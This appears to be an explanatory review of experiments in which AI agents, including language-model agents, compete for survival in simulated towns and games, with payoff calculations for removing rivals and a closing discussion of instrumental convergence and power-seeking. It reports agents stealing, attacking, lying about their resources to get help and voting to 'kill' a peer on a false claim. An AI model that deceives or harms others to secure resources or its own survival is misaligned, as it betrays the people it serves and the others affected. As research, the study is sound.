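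The Grok town turned violent within hours. At 18:25 on the first day, one agent punched another, which hit back within the minute. About an hour later, a third agent threatened the second and stole its credits, and the victim threatened the thief in return. Five agents had broken the rules by the end of the day. According to Fortune (2026), all the town's agents died within four days, after 183 recorded crimes.

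The Grok agents did not necessarily kill one another. The survival figures do not separate deaths by cause, so the agents may have died from theft, neglect or some combination of the two. In the other towns, more crime did not mean more deaths. Gizmodo reports that the GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes, yet all ten died within a week because they neglected to keep themselves alive. The Gemini agents committed more crimes than the Grok agents over the full 15 days, and all ten survived.

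All ten Claude agents survived without committing a recorded crime. However, Akkil and colleagues compared agents' pleas for help with payment records and found 18 cases in which Claude agents had misrepresented their resources, the most in any town. They did this mostly by claiming to have no credits when they had some. These agents competed for the means of survival by deception instead of force, so a count of attacks would not include this competition.

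### A Claude agent retaliates

The researchers also compared how often each model broke the rules among its own kind and in the mixed town.

| Model | Violations as a share of actions, own town | Violations as a share of actions, mixed town | Agents in mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% | 3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% | 2 |

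Kade, an agent whose role was to take risks and publish the results, committed all the Claude violations. A Gemini agent called Flora had been burning buildings since the fourth day. On the tenth day, after Flora had repeatedly burned Kade's home and the library, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. The agent in the same role in the all-Claude town broke no rules.

Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that agents adopt the standards of those around them. The change in Kade's rate is weak evidence for it. Kade committed three violations in 4,122 actions in the mixed town and none in 1,826 in the Claude town, but at the mixed town's rate there would still be about a one-in-four chance of seeing none in the Claude town. The sequence of events is more informative, because Kade acted only against the agent that had harmed it and listed the fires in its threat.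 That looks like retaliation against one offender.

Grok's violation rate fell more than tenfold in the mixed town. The researchers attribute this to restraint by the peaceful majority, but part of the drop may have come from giving Grok agents roles that encouraged less conflict. Each role came with a written description. The "conflict mediator" was told to create productive conflict, through physical confrontation if necessary. The "resource strategist" was told to use its resources to win loyalty or destabilize rivals, and the "intelligence specialist" was told to take what it could. In the Grok town, the agents in these three roles fought first. In the mixed town, Gemini agents were the mediator and the strategist, while two of the three Grok agents were a scientist and an engineer.

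Neither an agent's role nor its model fully explains its behavior. The Claude town had the same ten role descriptions and no violence, and the risk researcher broke rules in 3.6% of its actions when it ran on Grok. In the mixed town, two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations, while the third, the conflict mediator, committed only three.

The general prompt also gave agents a reason to fight. It required them to maintain their "influence" and listed punching and intimidation among the ways to do so, while adding that physical violence was criminal. The experiment therefore measures how models respond to an explicit temptation, not whether they would think of violence unprompted.

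The figures come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times, though they do not report how many, and found the same general outcome with varying numbers. They chose cheaper models because running agents for 15 days is expensive, and they caution against using the results to rank companies' models. Some counts are also hard to reconcile, such as the number of fires attributed to Flora, which is 56 in one place and 28 in another.

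Emergence has since run a second version with seven towns over 16 days, introducing events such as phishing attacks and false information. According to 华尔街见闻's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, agents in one scenario accepted a false claim from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. Where a majority can vote to remove a member, agents may do lethal harm without any of them being violent.

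### When staying alive costs more

The experiments above compare models under fixed conditions, but *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) varies whether agents have scarce, moderate or abundant resources. Some models almost never broke the rules, while others committed up to 36 transgressions in one simulation even when resources were abundant, so harm evidently does not require scarcity.

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, raised the pressure more gradually in a world called Survival Arena. Sixteen agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shared a nine-by-nine grid. Each agent lost food every turn as "upkeep" and died when it had none left. Agents could gather, trade, rest, train or attack another agent on the same square, and the prompt contained no advice about strategy. A game lasted up to 60 turns.

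| Upkeep per turn | Attacks | Attacks per turn | Trades | Turns played | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first run) | 76 | 1.3 | 11 | 60 | 3 |
| 2 (second run) | 85 | 1.4 | 12 | 60 | 4 |
| 4 | 63 | 1.1 | 12 | 60 | 2 |
| 5 | 61 | 1.0 | 29 | 60 | 2 |
| 6 | 39 | 0.7 | 16 | 58 | 1 |
| 7 | 19 | 1.0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |

The number of attacks fell by about three-quarters as upkeep rose, mainly because agents died sooner and had fewer turns to attack. At the lowest upkeep, agents took 648 actions, about 12% of which were attacks. At the highest, they took 201, about 9% of which were attacks. Hunger therefore did not make the agents much more or less violent.

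Pasichnyk's main claim is that cooperation peaks under moderate pressure, since trades rose to 29 at an upkeep of 5 and then fell. This pattern also depends on using the number of trades rather than their share of actions. Completed trades rose from under 2% of actions at the lowest upkeep to 4% at the highest. The moderate setting produced the most trades because agents had both a strong reason to trade and enough time. Each level except the lowest had only one run, so the peak could be partly due to chance.

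Even at the lowest upkeep, 2 units per turn, there was not enough food for all 16 agents. The eight food sites together produced 24 units per turn, enough for 12 agents at that upkeep and for fewer than five at an upkeep of 5. But only three or four agents survived at the lowest upkeep, so attacks or poor foraging must have killed many of the others.

The Claude models were peaceful in Masumori and Ikegami's test, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet attacked repeatedly in Survival Arena without being instructed to. The two results are not directly comparable, because the earlier test did not include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an attack in Survival Arena can wound its target without killing it.

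In another run, Pasichnyk kept upkeep at 2 but let agents reproduce. Half of them could propose to mate, and the other half could accept or refuse. The agents made no attacks, and 12 were alive after 40 turns. Pasichnyk attributes the peace to competition for mates, in which attacking a possible partner would be self-defeating. The run also used a smaller grid and a new version of the software, and let agents send messages, so the cause is uncertain.

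### Donating to death

In Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, thinking itself uses up the means of survival. → 

Agents gain energy by answering exam questions correctly and lose it with each word they generate, and larger models use more energy per word. An agent that runs out shuts down until another agent donates some. Five small open models played 30 rounds together, and the researchers repeated each setting five times.

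Whether the agents helped one another depended largely on the goal in their prompt. When the prompt told each agent to maximize its own energy, no agent donated. When it told them to maximize the group's total, the agent running on Gemma 4 E4B spent 29% of its actions on donations, mostly to revive the two largest models. Under this group goal, it shut down at least once in 40% of runs, compared with none under the selfish goal. Its donations did not clearly help the group, because the larger models used more energy than they earned.

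Halving the number of questions made little difference. Under the group goal, the Gemma agent's donations fell slightly, to 24% of its actions. Donations stopped when the researchers no longer deducted extra energy from larger models, because no agent then ran out. The agents donated only when they had a shared goal and one of them was in need.

In a separate setting, agents could use 10 units of energy to sabotage a question so that nobody could earn anything from it. Only one agent did so, four times, and only under the selfish goal. This is weak evidence of restraint, because an agent that sabotaged a question lost energy and gained none, so one trying to maximize its own energy had little reason to do it. Hansen and colleagues also did not test sabotage in combination with the shortage of questions.

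### Voting a member out

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) studies a fishing game in which five agents share a lake for 12 rounds. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round, and one that can't cover this from its catch or savings is permanently eliminated. The fish left in the lake double, up to a maximum that depends on the setting. Agents can also write laws as short computer programs, including laws that exile a member, which take effect if a majority votes for them.

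In the abundant setting, the lake can supply 50 units per round, more than the 35 that five agents need. In the harshest setting, it eventually supplies only 28, exactly enough for four, so an agent must leave or starve unless the group has savings.

Rehm tested eight models, with five runs each in every setting. When fish were abundant, the power to make laws raised the share of runs that finished without starvation from 52.5% to 75%, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In the harshest setting, the share was 0% without this power and 2.5% with it. Exile laws whose preview named the member to be removed made up 17% of proposals across all three settings, and fewer than 2% of them passed.

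In the harshest setting, a starting reserve of 100 units raised the share of groups that survived without starvation to 27.5%, and proposals to exile members nearly disappeared. The shortfall in that setting is seven units per round, so the reserve could cover it for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasts. Letting the models reason at length before acting produced the same survival rate, but all 11 groups that succeeded this way had removed members. With the reserve, ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members.

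Rehm measured the models' willingness to be exiled by having them vote repeatedly on the same law under different circumstances. These votes were separate from the games and removed nobody. Agents accepted their own removal more often when fish were scarcer, in 4% of votes when fish were abundant, 8% when they were barely sufficient and 34% when there were too few.

### How wording changes the outcome

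Adding one sentence changed the agents' votes more than scarcity did. In the harshest setting, agents reminded of their duty to the community accepted their own removal in 91% of votes, compared with 2.5% when they were told to act in their own interest. Averaged over all settings, the appeal to duty made agents only 6 percentage points more willing to remove someone else, while the appeal to self-interest made them 13 points more willing.

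Agents were also more likely to approve a law when its harm was delayed. They approved it in 8% of votes when its preview named the member it would remove at once, and in 55% when the removal would happen only in a later round. Two-thirds of them mentioned the delayed removal in their explanations, so most had not overlooked it. Stating that removal required evidence and a prior warning, which the law did not provide, reduced support for removing another agent by 28 points, compared with only 10 points for stating that the exiled agent would die.

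A prompt can also lead to aggression without any instruction to attack. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes agents whose instructions stressed their own survival and reproduction. In a world with scarce resources, one of them decided that another agent of its own type was its most dangerous competitor and attacked it on the second step. The victim never struck back and spent its turns trying to arrange joint hunts with a group of agents that had moral instructions. That group killed the attacker on step 15. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how common such aggression is.

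Information about rivals can have a similar effect to wording. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), 20 GPT-5-mini agents built industry and armies while drawing on a shared natural resource. Attackers could seize a weaker neighbor's industry. Attacks nearly tripled when agents could see their neighbors' stocks, probably because they could pick out weak targets. Longer games may explain part of the increase, since groups with this information were also less likely to exhaust the shared resource.

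When agents could announce their planned attacks, attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per game, and the average share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%. But the share of games that ended in the extinction of the whole group also fell, from 40% to 7%.

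## How respawn, crowding and scarcity change the payoff from removing a rival

Killing a rival helps an agent in some of these worlds and wastes its time in others, even when the weapons are similar. The worlds differ in many rules at once, so comparing their attack rates shows little about the effect of any one rule. A simple calculation shows how each rule should affect the value of a kill, and the experiments can then support or contradict it. The calculation is an illustration with arbitrary numbers and does not come from any of the studies.

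### When a removal pays for itself

Suppose that two agents share a supply of L apples per step, and neither can collect more than K per step. While both are in play, each collects min(L/2, K), the smaller of half the supply and its own limit. While one is out, the other collects min(L, K). An attack takes c steps, during which the attacker collects nothing. It succeeds with probability p, and success removes the rival for N steps. On average, the attack pays if:

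p × N × [min(L, K) − min(L/2, K)] > c × min(L/2, K)

The left side is the extra harvest while the rival is away, and the right side is the harvest the attacker misses while attacking.

Suppose two agents share a supply of 0.4 apples per step, and each can collect at most 0.5 per step. Each collects 0.2 apples per step when sharing and 0.4 when alone. An attack has a 50% chance of success and takes five steps, during which the attacker misses out on 1 apple. If a removal lasts 25 steps, the attack yields an average of 2.5 extra apples, which more than makes up for the loss. If it lasts only five steps, the average is 0.5, so the agent should keep picking apples.

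The next table changes the supply and keeps everything else the same.

| Apples per step (L) | Harvest when sharing | Harvest when alone | Removal must last longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 steps |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 10 steps |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15 steps |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 40 steps |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Never pays |

At 1.2 apples per step, each agent already collects as many as it can, so it gains nothing by removing the rival, however long the rival is gone. This matches the result in Leibo and colleagues' most abundant worlds, where agents did not learn to attack.

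Once one agent could collect the whole supply, further scarcity doesn't change whether an attack is worthwhile. Halving the supply from 0.4 to 0.2 halves both the gain from an attack and the harvest missed while attacking. Real games are probably less tidy, because apples appear irregularly and an agent can face a local shortage in a world that is plentiful on average. An agent with no apples in sight misses almost nothing by attacking, so the calculation overstates how much an agent loses by attacking when food is very scarce. This may be why the agents in Perolat and colleagues' study first started tagging when apples had nearly run out.

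### Discounting and permanent removal

A learning agent gives less weight to later apples. With a discount factor of γ, N steps of extra harvest count for only (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ) steps. If γ is 0.99, removing a rival for 25 steps is worth about 22 steps of extra harvest, removing it for 100 steps is worth about 63, and removing it permanently is worth 100. Permanent death therefore makes a kill only about four and a half times as valuable as a 25-step removal.

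At a discount factor of 0.9, removing a rival for 25 steps is worth about 9.3 steps, and removing it permanently is worth 10. An agent that discounts the future this heavily has almost no extra reason to kill when death is permanent.

Discounting can also turn an attack from a net gain into a net loss, because the attacker misses apples immediately but benefits only after the five steps of the attack. In the example with 0.4 apples per step and a 25-step removal, a discount factor of 0.99 gives a discounted gain of about 2.1 apples and a loss of about 1. At 0.9, the gain is 0.55 and the loss is 0.82, so the agent does better not to attack. Even a permanent removal would bring only 0.59. The direction of this effect agrees with Leibo and colleagues' finding that agents with higher discount factors attacked more.

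### What death costs the agent that dies

Unless the designer adds a penalty for death, a trained agent that dies loses only the reward it would otherwise have collected. Suarez and colleagues gave their agents a reward of 1 for every tick alive, with a discount factor of 0.99. An agent that could expect to live indefinitely therefore lost 100 in discounted reward by dying, while one that would have starved in five ticks lost only 4.9.

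Hunger can make an agent more willing to risk a fight because it has less to lose. In a hypothetical fight under the 2019 rules of Neural MMO, an agent has a 50% chance of killing its neighbor and otherwise dies at once. A kill brings enough food and water for ten more ticks. An agent with five ticks left would have a return of 4.9 if it did nothing and an average of 7.0 if it fought. An agent that expected to live for 60 ticks would have a return of about 45 if it did nothing, but only about 25 if it fought.

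This effect of scarcity is separate from competition for the victim's share. It would persist even if a new agent instantly took the victim's place, because the attacker fights for what the victim is carrying.

Designers can add a death penalty, but its effect depends on the other rewards. *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (Khan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) deducted 1 point for dying and 0.01 points for each step. At a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that never ate again would lose up to 1 point by staying alive, about as much as by dying. The death penalty would then do little more than cancel the benefit of dying early to avoid the step penalty. Each item of food was worth 5 points, so an agent with good prospects of eating would lose far more from missing future meals than from the death penalty.

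A penalty for dying makes attacking riskier, which should discourage agents from starting fights. But it also makes an armed neighbor more dangerous, which is a reason to strike first. The calculation can't show which effect is stronger, because that depends on how often the first strike succeeds.

Permanent death affects learning as well as the payoff. In the survival game of *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), dead agents stay inactive and invisible until every other agent has died. The paper raises the possibility that better agents, by living longer, would gather more experience and pull further ahead. Its experiments showed no such divergence over 100 million interactions with the environment. If it did happen, agents that died early would have fewer chances to learn how to avoid being killed.

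### Why a crowd dilutes the gain

With two agents, the survivor gets all the food its rival would have eaten. With more, the survivors share it. Suppose that n agents split a scarce supply L equally, and that the supply would still be scarce with one agent fewer. Each agent's harvest rises from L/n to L/(n − 1) when a rival disappears, a gain of L/[n(n − 1)] per step. The attacker misses L/n for each of the c steps it spends attacking. The attack therefore pays if:

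p × N / (n − 1) > c

The supply cancels out, as it did for two agents, so it doesn't affect whether an attack is worthwhile. With a 50% chance of success and a five-step attack, the removal must last more than ten steps to be worthwhile with two agents, 110 steps with 12 agents and 1,270 steps with 128. A removal of 25 steps is worthwhile with three agents but not with four. If future gains are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, even permanent removal stops being worthwhile at 11 agents.

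Agents have a reason to let others do the fighting, because all the survivors share the food that a removal frees. With 12 agents, the attacker receives only one-eleventh of that food, and the other ten survivors receive the rest without fighting. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) includes a territory game in which a bystander can take a victim's whole share. In one test, a visitor joins eight fairly aggressive agents that can remove one another and claim parts of the map. According to the paper, the visitor's best strategy is often to wait for a battle and then take over the land of the agents that were removed. This is the designers' assessment of the game, not a measured result, but it shows how a kill can benefit a third party more than the killer.

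Twelve agents learned to tag one another in Perolat and colleagues' game, even though a removal lasted only 25 steps. This is consistent with the formula if a successful hit takes fewer than about 2.3 steps of effort on average. The beam in their main experiment was ten squares long and five wide, so agents could hit a rival without careful aim and could hit several at once.

Two other differences make tagging more profitable in their game than in the calculation. First, agents compete mainly with those nearby, so three or four may share a victim's food instead of 12, and an agent that guards a patch with one entrance may not share it at all. Second, apples grow back faster when more of them remain, so removing a rival increases the supply as well as each survivor's share.

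Crowding also brings rivals closer, which shortens the attack. If agents are scattered evenly over a fixed map, doubling their number reduces the distance to the nearest one by about 30%. But it also doubles the number of agents that share the gain, or slightly more. The time a rival must stay removed to justify an attack therefore still rises with population, though more slowly than the formula implies. This rise applies only when agents kill for a larger share of the food. If they kill to take what the victim carries, the attacker doesn't share the gain, and more victims within reach can only make attacks more attractive.

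### An experiment that added agents but no food

Khan and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of population size directly. They adapted a food game from the MAgent simulator, placing 160 items of food in the center of the map. After training the agents, they ran 100 games of 200 steps with each of two population sizes.

| | 230 agents | 630 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Food items per agent | 0.70 | 0.25 |
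| Average number of survivors | 227 | 490 |
| Share of agents that died | 1.3% | 22% |
| Food left at the end | 0 | 0 |

According to the paper, agents in the smaller population gathered food and did not kill one another, although an average of three died. In the larger population, agents near the food rushed to eat it, while those farther away began killing. Deaths rose about 47-fold, from three to 140. The number of possible pairs of agents rose only 7.5-fold, so more potential opponents alone do not explain the increase.

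This may not contradict the idea that crowding reduces the gain from a kill, because the experiment can't separate crowding from scarcity. The amount of food stayed the same as the number of agents grew, so food per agent fell by almost two-thirds. Location also matters. An agent far from the center had little chance of reaching the food before others ate it, so it gave up less by fighting than an agent next to the food did.

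Agents may also have been rewarded directly for killing. Khan and colleagues write in one place that killing earned a reward, and in another that it brought a small negative reward. They report an average reward of 946 for the smaller population, although eating all 160 items of food, at 5 points each, would earn the whole group only 800 points. The agents must have had some other source of reward, which may have included attacks.

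The training method raises a similar doubt because it adjusted a single network to increase the combined reward of all the agents. If a kill only transfers food from one agent to another, it can't raise the combined reward, and the penalty for a death lowers it. Either killing brought some other reward or the network had not learned to avoid it. The experiment shows that killing can increase sharply when a population grows and its food supply doesn't, but it doesn't show that individual agents killed to get a larger share of the food.

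### Replacing the dead

The gain from reduced competition lasts only until another agent takes the victim's place. If a new agent appears at once and eats as much as the old one did, N is effectively zero and the attacker has wasted its time. Whether the victim's death is permanent makes no difference, so a permanent death with instant replacement is worth less to the killer than a 25-step removal after which the same rival returns.

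Suarez and colleagues' world is close to this case, since an agent that dies when the world is full is replaced after about a tick. But newcomers enter at the edge of the map, so a killer in the interior may have the surrounding food to itself until another agent arrives. The rival is effectively removed for as long as a competitor takes to reach the area, which can be a long time in a remote part of the map.

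Two other reasons to kill remain even if the replacement appears right beside the killer, and the first is loot. Attackers in the 2019 version of Neural MMO took food and water in proportion to the damage they did, and a replacement's arrival did not undo that gain. Masumori and Ikegami similarly let language-model agents take a victim's energy.

The other reason is self-defense. If an agent expects a further return of 60 and its neighbor has a 10% chance of killing it, removing that neighbor is worth about 6, provided the replacement is less dangerous. The replacement may well be less dangerous at first, because it has to find the agent before it can attack.

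Replacement can even make killing more profitable by supplying a stream of victims. The 2019 world guarded against this by giving newcomers 15 ticks of immunity. Without it, an agent waiting at the edge could have found victims quickly, each well stocked with food and water. An agent could see only seven tiles in each direction, so the immunity gave a newcomer time to move well out of sight, although an attacker could follow it.

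Spawn protection reduces attacks on newly spawned agents without changing what other kills are worth. If newcomers can attack while protected, a long period of immunity could let them do so without risk. Hawili and colleagues limit protection to three ticks in their team game.

### When the last survivor wins

Under a last-survivor rule, agents may have to remove their rivals eventually, but they don't have to do it themselves or do it early. Suppose that n equally good players compete for one prize. Each has a chance of 1/n of winning. If two of them fight until one dies, the winner of the fight then has a chance of 1/(n − 1). Starting the fight is worthwhile only if the attacker's chance of winning it exceeds:

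(n − 1)/n

The attacker needs better than a 94% chance of winning the fight with 16 players left, 75% with four, and 50% with two. Players who stay out of a fight benefit from every death, so a sensible agent should avoid evenly matched fights early and become more willing to fight as the field shrinks. Like the food calculation, this leaves out skills and equipment that an early fighter might acquire. Those advantages may explain why the winner of the NeurIPS 2022 competition did well by fighting while others held back.

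A rule that rewards only the winner can also make fighting hard to learn. In the free-for-all version of Pommerman, four players place bombs on a small grid, and the last one standing wins. *Backplay* (2018) describes a reward of 1 for winning and −1 otherwise, given only at the end of the game. An agent's own bombs can kill it, and *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (2019) notes that agents commonly settle on placing no bombs. These agents can still win when their opponents accidentally blow themselves up, and they are then rewarded for actions that had nothing to do with the win.

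Such an agent may look peaceful only because it does not know how to attack safely. *Backplay* trained agents starting from positions near the end of a recorded game and gradually moved the starting point earlier. Those agents learned to beat strong computer opponents and to throw bombs, while agents trained from the normal starting position learned nothing of note. Both groups played under the same rule for winning, so the passivity came from the difficulty of learning.

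### How ending the game can protect a rival

In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, Fanti (2023) compared several rules for rewards and endings in one survival game. Two agents moved around a walled room, picked up healing items and could strike each other at close range. A circular safe zone shrank until it disappeared. Agents outside it lost health, and dead agents did not respawn.

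In one version, each agent earned a reward of 1 for every step it survived, and the game continued until both were dead. The agents did not look for each other, but they almost always attacked when a rival came within range. In another version, the game ended as soon as only one agent was alive, and kills fell almost to zero. The agents still used the attack action when nobody was nearby, but almost stopped when a rival was within range.

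Under the second rule, an agent that killed its rival also ended its own supply of rewards, although the rule sounds more competitive and Fanti classed it that way. If the survivor could have lived for another 300 steps, it lost a discounted return of about 95. Agents that avoided killing did not need to care about the rival for its own sake, since the game continued only while the rival was alive. Under the first rule, an agent could kill its rival and keep collecting rewards alone.

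In the second version, Fanti also penalized agents 1 point for each step they were dead. This hardly affects the comparison, because the game ended when the first agent died, so the penalty had no time to accumulate. The two versions with healing items alone therefore come close to isolating the effect of the ending. The evidence is still limited, because Fanti trained the agents for only 10 million steps, far fewer than the hide-and-seek agents had.

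Attacking also carried no penalty. The agents in the first version may have attacked nearby rivals because they had no reason to stop pressing the attack button, not because they had learned that killing was useful. The restraint in the second version is better evidence of learning, since those agents acted differently depending on whether a rival was in range.

A third version added 100 points for a kill and subtracted 100 for dying, but kills remained rare. Fanti suggests that the kill reward was too small compared with the reward for surviving longer. The discount factor of 0.99 allows a more exact explanation. An agent that kills its rival immediately receives 100. An agent that waits T steps and then kills receives 100 × (1 − 0.99ᵀ) for surviving and 100 × 0.99ᵀ for the kill, which also add up to 100. If the kill is certain, the agent therefore gains nothing by making it sooner.

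An uncertain kill is worth less because the agent loses 100 points if it loses the fight. With an even chance of winning, fighting immediately is worth zero on average, so waiting for a better opportunity is preferable as long as the agent can expect to collect some survival reward in the meantime. The agents in this version also followed the safe zone less reliably than the others, so poor learning may explain part of the result.

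Fanti repeated the rules with two teams of two. Agents again killed more often when the game continued until everyone was dead than when it ended with one surviving team, although kills were rare in both cases. Unlike in the one-on-one game, agents did not learn to spare opponents in range, possibly because killing the first member of a team did not end the game. They spread around the room instead, which Fanti attributes to the danger of standing near an opponent.

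Killed agents dropped the items they were carrying, but this gave others little reason to attack because agents rarely carried anything worth taking. They used healing items as soon as they picked them up, since saving them brought no advantage.

Other last-survivor games avoid this problem by scoring survival relative to the other players or to the length of the match, so agents have no reason to keep a rival alive to prolong the game. In the shooter ROAR, Wang and colleagues divide an agent's survival time by the actual length of the match. An agent that kills its three opponents in one minute therefore gets the same full survival score as one that takes five minutes. In *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge*, survival points depended on which team lasted longest.

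### Shrinking zones and points for kills near home

A shrinking safe zone forces agents together and prevents them from hiding indefinitely. In the NeurIPS 2022 competition, fog reduced the safe area from 128 by 128 tiles at the start to about 30 by 30 by step 1,024. If all 128 agents had survived, the space per agent would have fallen from 128 tiles to about seven. Agents outside the safe area took more damage the farther they were from it.

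As the zone closes, rivals become easier to reach, so attacks take less time. Food may also become scarcer because it comes from a smaller area. Agents have less time left to live, so they have less to lose in a fight. In ROAR, where a zone covers the whole arena after about 286 seconds, an agent that avoids every fight can only delay its death unless its opponents die first.

A shrinking zone doesn't necessarily lead to fighting, however. Fanti suggests that the agents that spared each other might learn to fight for the last safe space if they practiced the final phase more. But with only two agents, the reward rule gives them little reason to fight, because a kill would end the game and the killer would earn nothing more from having the safe space to itself.

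Hawili and colleagues use points instead of a closing zone to discourage hiding. Kills at the victim's own end of the map count double, so a team can win with 10 kills there instead of 20 elsewhere. A team that retreats to its own end after taking the lead gives away twice as many points with each death.

Killing a fighter gives the other team only a brief advantage in numbers, because dead fighters soon return and the bonus does not delay them. Most of the kill's value comes from the score. The double points also attract opponents to the place where dead fighters return, which makes the three ticks of spawn protection more important. Without them, a strong team could collect two points at a time from fighters that had just reappeared.

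### Rules of death in the main examples

The table lists rules that directly affect the value of removing a rival. The attacker's gain excludes any benefit from reduced competition, and the victim's penalty excludes the rewards it misses while out of play. A dash in the column for spawn protection means no agents enter or return during the game.

| World | Removal time | Replacement | Direct gain for the attacker | Added penalty for the victim | Spawn protection | End of the game |
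|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering (Leibo and colleagues) | Varied by the researchers | Same agent returns | None | None | None | 1,000 steps |
| Commons game (Perolat and colleagues) | 25 steps | Same agent returns | None | None | None | 1,000 steps |
| Neural MMO, 2019 (Suarez and colleagues) | Permanent | One new agent per tick below the cap | Food and water | None | 15 ticks | World continues after a death |
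| NeurIPS 2022 competition | Permanent | None | 0.5 points per kill | None | – | 1,024 steps |
| Survival (Khan and colleagues) | Permanent | None | Unclear | 1 point | – | 200 steps |
| Two-agent survival (Fanti) | Permanent | None | Dropped items, plus 100 points in one version | From 0 to 100 points | – | One agent left or all dead, depending on the version |
| Pommerman free-for-all | Permanent | None | None | 1 point for failing to win | – | One player left |
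| ROAR, competitive level (Wang and colleagues) | Permanent | None | A quarter of the maximum score per kill | None | – | One agent left or five minutes |
| Team battles (Hawili and colleagues) | Until the next group returns, at most 5 ticks | Same fighters return | 1 point, or 2 near the victim's base | None | 3 ticks | 20 points with a lead, or 300 ticks |

Permanent death is not enough to predict whether agents will kill, because it appears in worlds with very different incentives. In Neural MMO, other agents soon replace the victim, while in Pommerman each death brings the survivors closer to winning. In Fanti's second version, killing the only rival stops the killer's rewards.

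### Retaliation and deterrence

The food calculation assumes that a failed attack costs only time. In most of these games, the target can strike back. Suppose that an attack has a probability r of ending with the attacker removed instead of the target, for the same N steps. With two agents and scarce food, the attack then pays if:

(p − r) × N > c

If an attack takes five steps and has a 50% chance of removing a rival for 25 steps, it is worthwhile only when the attacker's own risk of being removed for that long is below 30%. If removal lasts 100 steps, the limit rises to 45%. Longer removals increase both the possible gain and the possible loss, but the five steps spent attacking matter less. An agent that is more likely to win than lose therefore has more reason to fight when removals are longer.

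Deterrence also requires agents that can remember who attacked them, and Leibo and colleagues' agents could not. Agents with memory, or language models that keep records of past attacks, might fight less when the removal time is longer, but the results from Gathering can't show whether they would.

Self-defense can discourage attacks even without a deliberate threat, by lowering p and raising r. In one test of the territory game in *Melting Pot*, a fairly aggressive visitor joins eight residents. The paper predicts that residents that divided the land peacefully but forgot how to defend themselves will do much worse than residents that can still fight. A low attack rate could therefore mean either that a group's members can defend themselves or that they have never met an attacker.

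### Which effects the experiments isolate

Leibo and colleagues provide the strongest evidence because they varied scarcity, removal time and the discount factor separately in one game. Their results cover two agents that return after each removal, so extending them to crowds or permanent death relies on the calculation. Perolat and colleagues also made a direct comparison by disabling the beam, but this tested how removals affected the supply of apples, not why agents attacked.

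Fanti's comparison gives weaker but direct evidence that the ending of a game can affect killing. Fanti's death penalty was combined with a kill reward, so their separate effects weren't measured. Khan and colleagues varied population size but kept total food constant, so larger populations also had less food per agent. A third test with 630 agents and about 440 items of food would have matched the smaller population's food per agent and shown the effect of crowding more clearly. The Neural MMO experiment that varied the spawn cap had combat switched off.

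The evidence for the effects of replacement, loot, spawn protection and extra points near home comes only from the games' rules and from comparisons between different games. None of these studies compares temporary and permanent removal in the same game while keeping everything else the same. Comparing the 2019 Neural MMO world with Gathering can't isolate the effect of that difference, because the two games also differ in the number of agents, the weapons and the loot.

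A more informative experiment would keep the loot in Neural MMO and leave each dead agent's place empty for 100 ticks instead of one. If agents kill to reduce competition for food, attacks per encounter should rise. They should change much less if agents kill to take what their victims carry or because a nearby rival is dangerous. Repeating the test without loot would help separate killing for loot from killing for safety.

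## Whether agents kill because it pays or because they are aggressive

An attack can benefit an agent without that benefit being the reason for it. Suppose two agents shoot their rivals equally often while apples are scarce, but when apples become plentiful, one stops and the other continues. The first agent's attacks were instrumental harm, a means of getting more apples. The second agent has an aggressive disposition, meaning it tends to harm opponents even when it gains nothing or loses something by doing so. The removal calculation shows only that shooting would benefit both agents while apples are scarce.

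### The instrumental argument

The instrumental account derives attacks from four premises:

1. Rivals consume something the agent needs, or they threaten the agent.
2. The agent is able to remove them.
3. Removing them costs the agent less than it gains.
4. Training finds policies that take advantage of this.

If all four premises hold, trained agents will remove rivals even though their reward has no term for harm. The account also implies that attacks should be rare where a premise fails, and several games fit this. In the most abundant worlds of Leibo and colleagues, rivals did not reduce the food an agent could eat, and agents did not learn to attack. In one version of Fanti's game, a kill ended the killer's own supply of reward, and kills almost disappeared. In Pommerman the fourth premise fails, since agents that blow themselves up while exploring often never learn to use bombs.

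Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, gave the argument a general form that doesn't require hostility. A system with almost any goal, even winning at chess, can pursue that goal better with more resources and can't pursue it after being destroyed. Omohundro concludes that such a system will acquire resources and protect itself, with no built-in concern about whom it hurts.

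Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the argument conflates two claims: that some things, such as money or power, would help with many goals, and that agents will therefore pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too.

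This objection is weak for the agents in Gathering, whose only reward is apples, but stronger for language models, which are trained on far more than the game they are playing. Competing considerations from that training may be why five of the eight models Masumori and Ikegami tested never attacked a neighbor whose energy they could have taken.

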